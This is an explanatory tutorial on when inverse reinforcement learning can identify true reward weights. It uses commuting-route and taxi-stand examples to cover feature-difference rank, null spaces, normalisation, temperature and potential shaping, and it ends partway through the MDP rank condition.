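# When feature diversity lets inverse reinforcement learning recover the true reward weights

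## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function, a rule that scores how good each action is, from the behaviour of someone who acts on it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. People studied the inverse problem before it had this name. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts that Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its cost function, and that economists took up similar problems in the 1970s. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for the machine-learning version in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

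One reason to infer a reward from behavior is that people find rewards hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remarked that they could drive competently but were not confident they could specify the reward for driving well, such as how much weight to give a safe following distance relative to speed or staying in the middle lane. Demonstrating is easier, but how much of the reward an observer can recover from a demonstration depends on how the demonstrator's options differ.

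### A driver and three routes

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy.

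Suppose a driver goes from home to work every morning. The states are junctions, the actions are the roads leading out of them, and a trajectory is a complete route. Each road has a feature vector φ, which lists its minutes, its toll in dollars and its scenic kilometres. The reward for a road is θ·φ, the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The observer does not know the weights θ. A route's feature total is the sum of the feature vectors of its roads. (With γ below 1, later roads would count for less, but γ = 1 is adequate for a commute.) In this example, the true weights are −0.2 per minute, −0.5 per dollar and +0.15 per scenic kilometre.

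| Route | Minutes | Toll ($) | Scenic km | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 20 | 5 | 0 | −6.5 |
| Town road | 30 | 0 | 0 | −6.0 |
| Coast road | 35 | 0 | 10 | −5.5 |

The feature difference δ between two routes is one route's feature total minus the other's. For the coast road minus the motorway, δ = (15, −5, 10), and the driver prefers the coast road by θ·δ = 1.0.

The weighted sum is an assumption, but a less restrictive one than it looks. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a study of reward inference in two-player games, notes that any reward over finitely many action pairs is a weighted sum if each pair gets its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 elsewhere. It adds that a better choice of features can need far fewer weights. The usual practice is to use few features and build any nonlinearity into them. For example, modelling a driver who minds the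 second half hour more than the first requires a feature for minutes beyond thirty. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) traces this defence of linear rewards to Ng and Russell.

The features can also be wrong, in which case no θ is correct. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of route-choice research, lists possible explanations for a driver avoiding a toll road: dislike of the price, a school deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, poor information, a gap in the GPS record, or congestion. A sufficiently flexible reward model can absorb the effects of all of them into its estimated reward.

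### Two kinds of expert

The observer also needs a theory of how the driver turns rewards into choices. The simplest theory is that the driver is an expert who always takes a best option. Such a driver takes the coast road every morning, so the observer learns that the coast road beats the other two routes, but not by how much. Raising the scenery weight from 0.15 to 0.5 would not change the record of trips.

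A noisy expert takes better options more often, with probabilities given by the softmax formula. For routes with feature totals φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the probability of route i is

P(i) = exp(θ·φᵢ / β) / Σⱼ exp(θ·φⱼ / β)

where β is the temperature. At β = 1 the driver in the table takes the coast road on about 51% of mornings and the motorway on 19%. At β = 0.25 the figures are 87% and 2%; at β = 4 they are 38% and 29%, which is not far from rolling a die. As β falls to zero the noisy expert turns into one who always takes a best option. What makes the model so useful for inference is that frequencies carry magnitudes. The logarithm of the ratio between the coast road's probability and the motorway's is exactly θ·δ/β.

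When the driver chooses one road at a time, each choice has to take account of where the road leads. The softmax then applies to Q(s, a), the reward of taking road a at junction s plus γ times the expected value of the next junction:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / β) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / β)

The value of a junction is β times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q/β) over its roads, a smoothed version of the maximum Q. For an undiscounted trip over a fixed network to a fixed destination, Tran and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the road choices at each junction and get the formula above, a softmax over whole routes.

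Economists and computer scientists derived this rule in different ways. In the economists' version, every option receives a random shock on each occasion, drawn from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), and the driver takes whichever option then looks best. In the machine-learning version, the driver maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, which rewards spreading choices out. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching scales the two versions give the same policy, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Tran and colleagues caution that the two can still make different predictions about what would happen after an intervention.

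Notation differs between papers. Cao and colleagues write λ for the temperature, and Tran and colleagues write μ. Kang uses β for the discount factor. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* uses an inverse temperature η, so a high η means a nearly perfect expert.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even when an observer knows an expert's optimal policy exactly, the policy does not determine the reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, all routes are equally good, so taking the coast road every day is optimal, and so is driving in circles. Ng and Russell noted this and used the term degeneracy for the general problem that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposed picking a reward from that set that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. This breaks the tie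 but does not show that the reward picked is the driver's.

Any constant reward explains the expert's behavior as well as zero does. Cao and colleagues, who credit Russell with calling the problem ill-posed in 1998, give a more plausible-looking example, which assigns any positive number to the action the expert takes in each state and zero to every other action. This reward fits the expert's behavior perfectly but contains no information beyond the policy itself.

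A noisy model of the expert rules out the zero reward, unless the expert chooses at random, because a driver with zero reward everywhere would take all routes equally often. Other incorrect rewards can still explain the expert's choices. In an MDP, the observer cannot detect potential shaping, which adds γ times the expected potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current state. Even in a single choice, where there is no next state, some features may always change together, so the observer cannot separate their weights.

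### Directions that the options leave out

Ignoring scenery, we can compare each of two toll roads with the free road beside it. Each row below shows the toll road's features minus the free road's.

| Comparison | Minutes | Toll ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | −10 | 5 |
| Tunnel | −20 | 10 |

Each dollar of toll saves two minutes on both roads, so the toll column is −½ times the minutes column. Columns are linearly dependent when one is a combination of the others, which for two columns means that one is a multiple of the other. The span of the rows is everything that scaling and adding them can produce, which here is only the line through the origin and (−10, 5). The rank is the number of independent directions in the span, so this matrix has rank 1 even though it has two rows and two columns.

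The null space is the set of weight changes that leave every row's product with the weights the same. For a change (v₁, v₂), the bridge row requires −10v₁ + 5v₂ = 0, or v₂ = 2v₁, and the tunnel row gives the same equation. So the null space consists of all multiples of (1, 2). Its dimension plus the rank always equals the number of columns.

With the true weights, (−0.2, −0.5), the bridge is worse than its free neighbour by 0.5 and the tunnel by 1.0. Adding a quarter of the null-space vector (1, 2) changes the weights to (0.05, 0) but leaves both margins the same. The new weights describe a driver who mildly enjoys time in the car and doesn't care about money. However many mornings we observe at the bridge and the tunnel, we can't distinguish this driver from the true one, who dislikes both delay and tolls. Another road could distinguish them. If a bypass saves 10 minutes for $2, its row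 is (−10, 2), which raises the rank to 2 and leaves only the zero vector in the null space. Taking the bypass gains the true driver 1.0 but loses the other driver 0.5.

The same logic applies to entire trajectories. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for noisy experts, the unidentifiable directions form the null space of the information matrix.

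### Four meanings of recovery

People who say that they have recovered a reward may mean quite different things, and the mathematics needed for each is different too.

Exact recovery means finding the true reward weights θ, including their scale. For a single choice, this requires a noisy expert, a known temperature, and feature differences between the options that span the whole feature space.

Recovering the reward up to an added constant means finding it except for one unknown number that is the same for every state and action. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can do this after seeing policies for the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. In their setting, decisions go on forever, so adding a constant doesn't change the policy. But trips end, and Tran and colleagues point out that a constant is harmless only if the length of the episode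 is fixed or otherwise controlled. If every road in the commute has −1 added to its reward, a route of three roads loses 3 and a route of eight loses 8, so the driver begins to avoid junctions. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this problem arises only if some combination of the features has the same value on every road, as a feature that counts roads would.

Recovery up to scale means finding the direction of θ but not its length. Doubling both θ and the temperature β leaves every softmax probability unchanged, so an observer who does not know β can recover only θ/β. That is often enough. The ratio of the time weight to the toll weight is 0.2/0.5 at any scale, so the driver will pay $0.40 to save a minute, or $24 an hour. Transport economists interpret such a ratio as the value of time only if the toll is not a proxy for something the model omits. If the expert always takes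 a best option, an observer can recover at most the direction of θ, and with only a few routes, usually just a range of directions.

The weakest claim is that the recovered weights reproduce the observed behaviour. At the bridge and the tunnel, the weights (0.05, 0) do this as well as the true weights, but their prediction fails once the bypass opens. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of policy forecasting, which holds that people's decision rules shift when their circumstances do, so a forecaster needs to know the rewards behind the rules. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour similarly distinguish recovering a reward to transfer it to a new environment from imitating an expert in the old one.

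### Matching features without finding the weights

The best-known early method, by Abbeel and Ng, aims only at imitation. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is θ times its expected feature total, which they call its feature expectations. If a learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then the two policies differ in value by at most ε for any weights of length at most 1. The learner therefore doesn't need to know the true weights.

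The algorithm alternates two steps. It finds weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin drops below ε, at which point a suitable random mixture of the collected policies comes within ε of the expert's feature total. The weights are used only to find these policies, and Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". Their bound on the number of demonstrations depends on the number of features, the discount factor, the desired accuracy and the tolerated chance of failure, but not on how varied the features are. Imitation doesn't require varied features, because the learner cannot go wrong in a direction in which all available policies have the same feature total.

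Feature matching also appears in the noisy-expert model. The gradient of the log-likelihood (the direction to adjust θ to make the demonstrations more probable) is the demonstrated feature total minus the total the model predicts, up to a factor set by the temperature. Fitting stops when the two totals agree. Because the softmax ties each policy to particular weights, agreement here determines θ, but only along directions in which changing θ changes behaviour. Along directions in the null space, the gradient is always zero, so fitting leaves that part of θ at its initial value.

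Anyone who wants to use the weights elsewhere has to examine the features before trusting the fit. The first thing to check is their rank, because no number of demonstrations can make up for a missing direction. The second is how much the options vary along the directions that are present, because any realistic amount of data gives a poor estimate along a direction in which they barely differ. Where directions are missing or vary too little, the remedy is to add options or environments that vary in them, then check the recovered weights on choices that were not used in the fitting.

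## Testing the rank for a single choice

The rank test uses only the features of the options, so an observer can run it before seeing any choices. This section covers one-off choices, such as picking a whole route from a list, where nothing depends on a next state.

### Why only differences count

Take two options, i and j, from the same menu. In the softmax formula, their probabilities have the same denominator, a sum over all the options on the menu. Dividing P(i) by P(j) cancels it, and taking the logarithm leaves

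ln(P(i) / P(j)) = θ·(φᵢ − φⱼ) / β = θ·δ / β

The left-hand side is the log-odds of i against j. We can estimate it as precisely as we like from a long enough record of choices, so if we know β, each pair of options gives one linear equation in the weights. Any feature value the two options share cancels out of δ. If rain lowers the reward of every route by 3, the driver's log-odds are the same on wet and dry mornings, so no record of trips will show how much the driver minds rain.

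A student made this mistake in May 2026 while trying to estimate separate weights for access time, waiting time and riding time with Biogeme, a program for fitting choice models. The program returned only an identification warning after zero iterations. The student doubted that the times were collinear, because the warning persisted with just one of them in the model. Bierlaire (2026), in *Re: Biogeme - Persistent Identification Issue*, replied that the code gave both routes exactly the same times. The times varied between rows of the data but never between the two routes in a row, so they cancelled out, leaving only the difference between the routes' constants (fixed bonuses for choosing a particular route) to estimate.

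The derivation relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows that a slightly stronger property implies the softmax. Suppose the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference in their values, and better options are always more likely. With three options, the ratios have to multiply while the differences add, and only an exponential function turns sums into products.

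Pitis also warns that the property fails for similar options. Suppose we list the two carriageways of the coast road as separate routes. At β = 1, the softmax now predicts that the driver will take the coast road on 67% of mornings instead of 51%. A real driver would more likely stay at 51% and split those mornings between the carriageways. The log-odds of either carriageway against the motorway would then be 0.31 instead of 1.0, although the driver's tastes have not changed. Nested logit models, the subject of Hess's *Nested logit* (2026), deal with this by grouping similar options and giving each group its own scale. It's simpler to merge exact duplicates first.

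### The difference matrix

Choose a reference option on each menu, subtract its feature vector from that of every other option, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix D. One reference per menu is enough, because the difference between any two other options is just one row minus another. If y lists the corresponding log-odds multiplied by β, then

y = Dθ

*Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, from the documentation of the reward-fitting package EconIRL, briefly proves that θ is unique if and only if D has full column rank. If D has full column rank, then DᵀD has an inverse and the only solution is θ = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀy. If it does not, there is a nonzero vector v with Dv = 0. Then D(θ + v) = Dθ = y, so θ and θ + v produce the same log-odds, and choices on these menus cannot distinguish them.

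Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, prove the equivalent result for pairwise comparisons, where the weights are identifiable if and only if the feature differences span the whole space. They also point out that otherwise there is no way to bound the error in the part of θ outside the span.

A menu of m options contributes at most m − 1 independent rows, so a single menu needs at least d + 1 options to identify d weights. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) uses this condition by requiring d + 1 feature vectors to be affinely independent, meaning that subtracting any one of them from the others gives linearly independent differences. Smaller menus can be pooled if the weights and temperature are the same throughout. The bridge, the tunnel and the bypass were three two-option menus that contributed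 one row each. Each row must compare options from the same menu. Monday's coast road minus Tuesday's motorway is not a row of D, since the driver never chose between them.

Each row should also have zeros for the features that the expert ignores, which can lower or raise the rank. In Bower and Balzano's model, people comparing two items look only at the features that stand out most between them, and the observer knows which ones those are. If a driver looks only at minutes at both the bridge and the tunnel, the rows become (−10, 0) and (−20, 0), and the toll weight cannot be identified. If the driver instead looks only at minutes at the bridge and only at the toll at the tunnel, the rows are (−10, 0) and (0, 10), and both weights can be identified.

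### How a weight goes missing

Consider a menu of three options with the feature vectors

A = (1, 0, 1), B = (0, 1, 1), C = (0, 0, 1)

These vectors are linearly independent, so we could solve for the three weights if we knew the three rewards. But choices give us only the differences between rewards. With C as the reference, the rows of D are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the rank is 2 and the null space consists of the multiples of (0, 0, 1).

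A noisy expert with weights (2, 1, 0) and β = 1 chooses A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. The log-odds relative to C are 2 for A and 1 for B, which are the first two weights. The third weight can't be recovered because all three options have the same amount of that feature, so weights of (2, 1, 50) or (2, 1, −50) would produce the same percentages. Adding a fourth option without the feature, (0, 0, 0), adds the row (0, 0, −1) to the matrix of differences from C and raises its rank to 3. Checking the rank of the raw feature vectors would have missed the problem, because those of A, B and C already have rank 3.

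Now suppose that the second feature is always twice the first, so the options are (1, 2, 1), (3, 6, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The rows are (1, 2, 0) and (3, 6, 0). If two options differ by x in the first feature, then

θ·δ = xθ₁ + 2xθ₂ = x(θ₁ + 2θ₂)

and the sum θ₁ + 2θ₂ is all that we can learn. If it is 4, the first two weights could be (4, 0), (0, 2) or (10, −3), which don't even agree on whether the second feature is good or bad. More options with the same ratio won't help, however large their features are.

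This can happen even when the raw features aren't proportional. A taxi fare of $5 plus $2 a kilometre isn't a multiple of the distance, but the difference in fare between two rides is always twice the difference in distance.

Category indicators cause the same problem less obviously. Suppose each route is a motorway, a town road or a coast road, and we give each type a feature that is 1 for routes of that type and 0 for the rest. The three indicators sum to 1 for every route, so the differences in indicators between any two routes sum to 0, and (1, 1, 1) is a null vector. Bonuses of 0, 0.3 and 0.8 for the three types therefore produce the same choices as bonuses of 1, 1.3 and 1.8. A second complete set of categories, such as types of road surface, adds a second null vector.

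According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, only A − 1 intercepts can be estimated when there are A alternatives. The same limit applies to the effects of any variable that describes the chooser or the occasion rather than the option. We can therefore estimate whether rain puts the driver off the coast road more than the motorway, and by how much, but not how much the driver dislikes rain.

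Intercepts also use up rank. Three routes give two rows, and two intercepts can fit any pair of log-odds by themselves. If the routes' minutes, tolls and scenery never change, the weights on those features therefore can't be estimated. The weight on minutes becomes identifiable only if travel times vary, for example because congestion affects the routes differently on different days.

### Running the test

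We can find the null vectors by inspection when there are two or three features, but with twenty we need a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes D as USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in weight space. Each column v has a singular value equal to the length of Dv, which measures how much the margins between options change when the weights move one unit along v.

1. Build D as above. Divide each nonzero column by a typical size for that feature, so that the choice between minutes and seconds doesn't affect the result.
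2. Compute the SVD. If D has fewer rows than columns, make sure that the software returns all the columns of V, because the extra ones are null directions too.
3. Find the singular values that are zero up to rounding error. Their directions span the null space. To return to the original units, divide each entry of a null vector by the number that divided its column.
4. Say in words what each null direction means.

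We can try this on the three routes of the commute, leaving the features in their original units. With the motorway as the reference, the town road's row is (10, −5, 0) and the coast road's is (15, −5, 10). The singular values are about 21.1 and 5.4, and the third column of V is a null direction proportional to (2, 4, −1). The driver would make the same choices if they minded minutes and tolls less and also cared less for scenery, provided the toll weight changed twice as much as the minute weight and the scenery weight half as much.

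Adding a tenth of that vector to the true weights (−0.2, −0.5, 0.15) gives (0, −0.1, 0.05). The true driver would pay $0.40 to save a minute, and a driver with the new weights would pay nothing, yet both have the same probability of choosing any given route. We therefore could not learn the value of the driver's time from choices among these three routes, however many we observed.

We can still identify a combination of weights c·θ if and only if c·v = 0 for every null vector v. For the minute weight alone, c = (1, 0, 0) and c·v = 2, so we can't identify it. For one extra minute together with two extra scenic kilometres, c = (1, 0, 2) and c·v = 0, so we can identify the combined value, which is 0.1 for both drivers. This check is especially useful when there are several null directions, because the SVD can return any perpendicular set of vectors that spans them, and a mixture of two simple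 directions may be hard to describe. Row reduction usually gives more readable vectors.

After fitting a model, fitting programs run a version of this test on the matrix of second derivatives of the likelihood. Biogeme warns the user when this matrix is close to singular. In *the second derivatives is close to singularity*, Andy (2022) asked whether the warning affected the validity and fit of a transport choice model. Bierlaire answered that the fit was unaffected but the estimates were not unique, and that the eigenvector in the program's report would help to find the parameters involved. A good fit is therefore no reason to ignore the warning. Bierlaire said that another possible cause was too little variability in the data. This corresponds to a small but nonzero singular value, where the weights are identifiable but the estimates are poor.

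Full rank guarantees a unique answer, but that answer can still be wrong if the reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features. EconIRL shows that the fitted weights are then a projection, the best linear approximation given how heavily the fit weights each row. Suppose a driver loses 1 unit of reward from a 10-minute delay but 4 from a 20-minute delay. D has full rank whether we fit either comparison alone or both together, but the weight per minute is −0.1 from the first, −0.2 from the second, and −0.18 from least squares with equal importance on both.

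### Repairing an exact dependence

The best fix is to add an option that breaks the dependence among the features. If no such option is available, the right fix depends on whether the dependence will still hold wherever we want to use the weights.

A full set of category indicators always fails the rank test, because every route has exactly one type. One type's weight can therefore be set to zero without changing any prediction, as long as the other weights are measured relative to it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly sets the reward of an arbitrary reference state to zero to handle rewards that differ only by a constant.

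Even then, some commonly reported numbers depend on the normalisation. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) finds that in the standard logit model, the normalisation doesn't affect changes in consumer surplus measured in money, but it does affect the level of surplus and percentage changes in it. If a new road raises a driver's expected reward from −6 to −5, the improvement is 17%. Adding 10 to the reward of every option changes no choice, but the same improvement becomes a rise from 4 to 5, or 25%.

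Other dependences hold only because of which options happen to be on the menu. Suppose again that the second feature is always twice the first and that we have learned θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 4. The true weights, which we don't know, are (3, 0.5). Then a new option appears with one more unit of the first feature and no more of the second, for a true gain of 3.

| Remedy | Weights after the remedy | Predicted gain from the new option |
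|---|---|---|
| Drop the second feature | 4 on the first | 4 |
| Merge the two features | 4 per package of one and two units | No prediction |
| Fix the second weight at 0.5 | (3, 0.5) | 3 |
| Use a prior centred on zero | (0.8, 1.6) | 0.8 |

Dropping one feature attributes its effect to the other, which is harmless only while the two vary together. Merging them uses the same arithmetic, but the label accurately describes what we measured, and it's obvious when a new option doesn't fit. Fixing a weight gives the right answer here only because 0.5 happens to be correct. That value has to come from other evidence, such as a survey or a different set of choices. Fixing the weight at zero for convenience is the same as dropping the feature.

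A prior is the probability distribution an observer assigns to the weights before seeing any choices. The one in the table is a normal distribution with the same spread for each weight. As data accumulate, the estimate approaches the shortest weight vector that satisfies θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 4, which is (0.8, 1.6). But if we measure the second feature in units twice as large and use the same prior, the estimate becomes (2, 1) in the old units, even though the driver's choices are the same. A penalty on large weights, which some fitting programs apply by default, has the same effect.

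So the prior determines the answer without adding evidence from behaviour. With this prior, the uncertainty along the null direction is exactly as wide after a million choices as before the first. Comparing the widths before and after is a good way to catch the problem in a Bayesian analysis, which will otherwise report an average and an interval with no sign of it. A prior may contain real knowledge, and then it's reasonable to use it. But the estimate along the null direction then comes from that knowledge rather than from the choices, and two people who start with different priors about that direction can go on disagreeing however much data they share.

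*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a richer model, in which a person's comparisons depend on rewards, attention and default responses. For any candidate rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed comparison probabilities exactly. These explanations therefore all have the same likelihood, and adding a prior, using a larger neural network or collecting more data of the same kind cannot by itself recover the true reward.

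### An expert who always takes a best option

Without noise, inequalities replace the log-odds equations. If the expert takes option c, then θ·(φ_c − φⱼ) ≥ 0 for every other option j. Each inequality confines the weights to a half-space, which is one side of a plane through the origin. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which credits the result to Ng and Russell, describes the weights consistent with an optimal policy as the intersection of such half-spaces.

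The intersection is a cone, because if θ satisfies the inequalities, so does any positive multiple of it, as does zero. We can therefore never recover the scale of the weights from such an expert's choices.

Suppose the expert chooses A from the menu of A, B and C. Then θ₁ ≥ θ₂ and θ₁ ≥ 0, while θ₃ can be anything. In the plane of the first two weights, the possible values form a wedge of 135 degrees. Seeing the same choice again doesn't narrow it. If we instead offer A against a new option, (0, 3, 1), and the expert chooses the new option, then 3θ₂ ≥ θ₁ and the wedge shrinks to about 27 degrees. The next question could narrow it further, and choosing questions well makes this much faster.

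The rank of D still matters. If v is a null vector, we can add any multiple of it, positive or negative, to θ without leaving the cone, so the cone contains a whole line, which in the example is the θ₃ axis. If D has full column rank, the cone contains no such line, but it usually still contains more than one direction. It can shrink to a single direction if the expert reveals enough ties, since each tie turns an inequality into an equation.

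*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) maps these regions for 200 small gridworlds. Some layouts narrow the weights to a thin wedge, while others leave a large region, typically when the best trajectories have features that are hard to tell apart. The paper attributes this variation in size to the directions of the feature differences rather than the amount of feedback.

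The scale is arbitrary, so researchers usually fix it by convention. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires the weight vector to have length 1, which also excludes the all-zero reward. The possible weight vectors then lie on a sphere, and the paper treats a demonstration as more informative the less of the sphere's surface remains consistent with it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires the rewards of all state-action pairs to be non-negative and sum to 1.

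Some conventions restrict the signs of the weights as well as their scale. The default search region in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* contains only non-negative weights, on the assumption that the designer has defined every feature so that more is better. In our example, that assumption alone would cut the 135-degree wedge to 45 degrees. This is useful if the signs are right, but they come from the designer's assumption rather than the expert's choices.

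### Scale and temperature

A noisy expert does reveal magnitudes, but only relative to the noise level β, so an observer who doesn't know β can recover at most θ/β. Adding options can't separate θ from β, because the log-odds depend only on their ratio for any δ. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) notes that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game behaves just like a highly irrational player in a high-stakes one.

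The usual solution is to set β = 1, which measures the weights in units of the noise. *logitr* (2022), a package for fitting these models, describes its standard coefficients this way and can instead estimate willingness to pay directly. We can also fix one of the weights. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) sets the weight on distance to −1, so the other weights show how far students would travel for each quality of a school. In route choice, *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) notes that setting the cost parameter to one turns the others into willingness to pay. Fixing a weight only works if it isn't zero and we know its sign.

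Sometimes the goal is to estimate the temperature itself. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) fixes the utility scale and estimates the sensitivity, which is the inverse of the temperature, to measure how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility. The estimate is always relative to that scale.

Hess shows that in a nested logit model with several scales, the analyst must fix exactly one by convention, however many groups of options the model has. The choices then determine the ratios of the other scales to it, except for groups with a single member. The same reasoning applies to a driver whose log-odds on weekends are half what they are on weekdays. If we assume the weights are the same all week, the temperature must double on weekends, but if we assume the temperature is the same, the weights must all halve.

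Comparing weights between people requires the same care. If a fit with β = 1 gives one driver the weights (−0.2, −0.5, 0.15) and another (−0.4, −1.0, 0.3), the second driver may care twice as much about the journey or may make choices that are half as noisy. Either way, both would pay $0.40 to save a minute.

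## Testing the rank in a Markov decision process

When a choice affects what the expert can do next, a noisy expert compares values of Q(s, a), which depend on the features of the available actions and on everything that follows. A feature that is the same for every action in a state can therefore still influence the choice through later states, and a feature that differs between the actions may have no influence if later steps cancel the difference.

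### Comparing long-run feature totals

A taxi driver waits at one of two stands, L and R. In each period, the driver either stays or moves to the other stand. Moves always succeed, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. Three features describe each state and action.

| State and action | In R | Moved | Progress towards R |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L, move | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| R, stay | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
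| R, move | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The driver's current rank determines the value of "in R", whatever the driver does next. In a one-off choice this feature would cancel, and we could not learn its weight. But moving from L puts the driver in R next period, so a driver who likes R has a reason to move.

We can illustrate this with each action's long-run feature total, the discounted sum of features from taking that action now and following a fixed policy afterwards. The table below shows the total for moving minus the total for staying, for a driver who chooses at random after the first action.

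| Moving minus staying | In R | Moved | Progress towards R |
|---|---|---|---|
| From L, this period only | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| From R, this period only | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| From L, long run | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| From R, long run | −0.9 | 1 | 0 |

Moving from L adds one period in R, discounted by 0.9. After that, a driver who chooses at random is equally likely to be at either rank, so the move has no further effect. For progress, moving from L earns 0.9 now, but the driver then starts the next period at R, where a random choice earns −0.55 on average instead of the 0.45 it earns at L. After discounting, that loss of 1 becomes 0.9, which cancels the gain.

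The long-run differences show that we can learn the weights on being in R and moving but not the weight on progress. If we used the differences for one period instead, we would wrongly conclude that we can learn the weights on moving and progress but not the weight on being in R.

### Why potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged

The progress feature cancels because it is potential shaping, with a potential of 1 at R and 0 at L. When the agent moves from L to R, the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9.

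The cancellation doesn't depend on the driver choosing at random. Let η(s) be any potential, with one number for each state, and let the shaped reward be

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[η(s′)] − η(s)

where s′ is the next state. Suppose that shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential, so that the new value is V(s) − η(s). The new Q is then

Q̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[η(s′)] − η(s) + γE[V(s′) − η(s′)] = Q(s, a) − η(s)

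The value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, η(s), so the softmax probabilities don't change. The value of the state, which is β times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q̃/β), also falls by η(s), as we supposed. With γ below 1, only one set of values satisfies these equations, so the supposition is correct.

We can also see the result by adding up the shaping terms along a trajectory. Each potential except the starting state's appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is −η(s₀), which the expert's choices cannot change.

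Cao and colleagues trace this result to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved it for experts who always take a best option. They add that for such experts, shaping does not account for all the rewards that fit a given policy in a given environment, although it does for noisy experts.

### What one environment determines

To see why, take the logarithm of the softmax formula, which gives β ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging, we get

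r(s, a) = β ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

If two rewards produce the same policy, they share the first term and can differ only in the terms that involve V. This difference is potential shaping, with the difference in their values as the potential.

Cao and colleagues prove in their main theorem that we can replace V(s) in the formula with any number v(s) for each state and get a reward for which v is the value function and π is the noisy expert's policy. So even if we know the policy perfectly, we can't infer anything about the values from it, and one environment determines the reward only up to shaping.

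Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state's value.

Suppose the taxi driver's true weights are 1 for being in R, −1 for moving and 0 for progress, with β = 1. This driver moves in 60.4% of the periods that start at L and 8.1% of those that start at R. All three rewards below produce exactly these percentages.

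| State and action | Weights (1, −1, 0) | Weights (1, −1, 5) | ln π(a given s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.93 |
| L, move | −1 | 3.5 | −0.50 |
| R, stay | 1 | 0.5 | −0.08 |
| R, move | 0 | −5 | −2.51 |

This driver actually likes being in R and mildly dislikes every move, but someone who read only the middle column would conclude that the driver loves travelling to R and hates leaving it.

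The last column sets v to zero everywhere, so the driver it describes has no reason to care about the next state. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume this by treating the demonstrator as myopic. The driver in our example does care about the next state, so that column's reward would mislead anyone who wanted to know how much the driver likes R.

### The rank test with shaping

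Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features can remove the ambiguity, because most shaping terms are not weighted sums of the features we chose. Substituting θ·φ for the reward gives one equation for each state and action:

θ·φ(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) = β ln π(a | s)

If we know the policy, β, γ and the transition probabilities, these equations are linear in the d unknown weights and n unknown values. Cao and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the values in any solution are genuine, so the solutions give exactly the weights that explain the policy.

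Let Φ be the matrix of features, with a row for each state and action and a column for each feature. Let B be the shaping matrix, with the same rows and a column for each state. The row of B for state s and action a has a 1 in the column for s, minus γ times the probability of each next state. For the taxi driver it is:

| State and action | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0.1 | 0 |
| L, move | 1 | −0.9 |
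| R, stay | 0 | 0.1 |
| R, move | −0.9 | 1 |

The columns of B span all the possible shaping terms (the sign of the potential doesn't matter). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer can recover the reward exactly if

rank [Φ, B] = rank Φ + rank B

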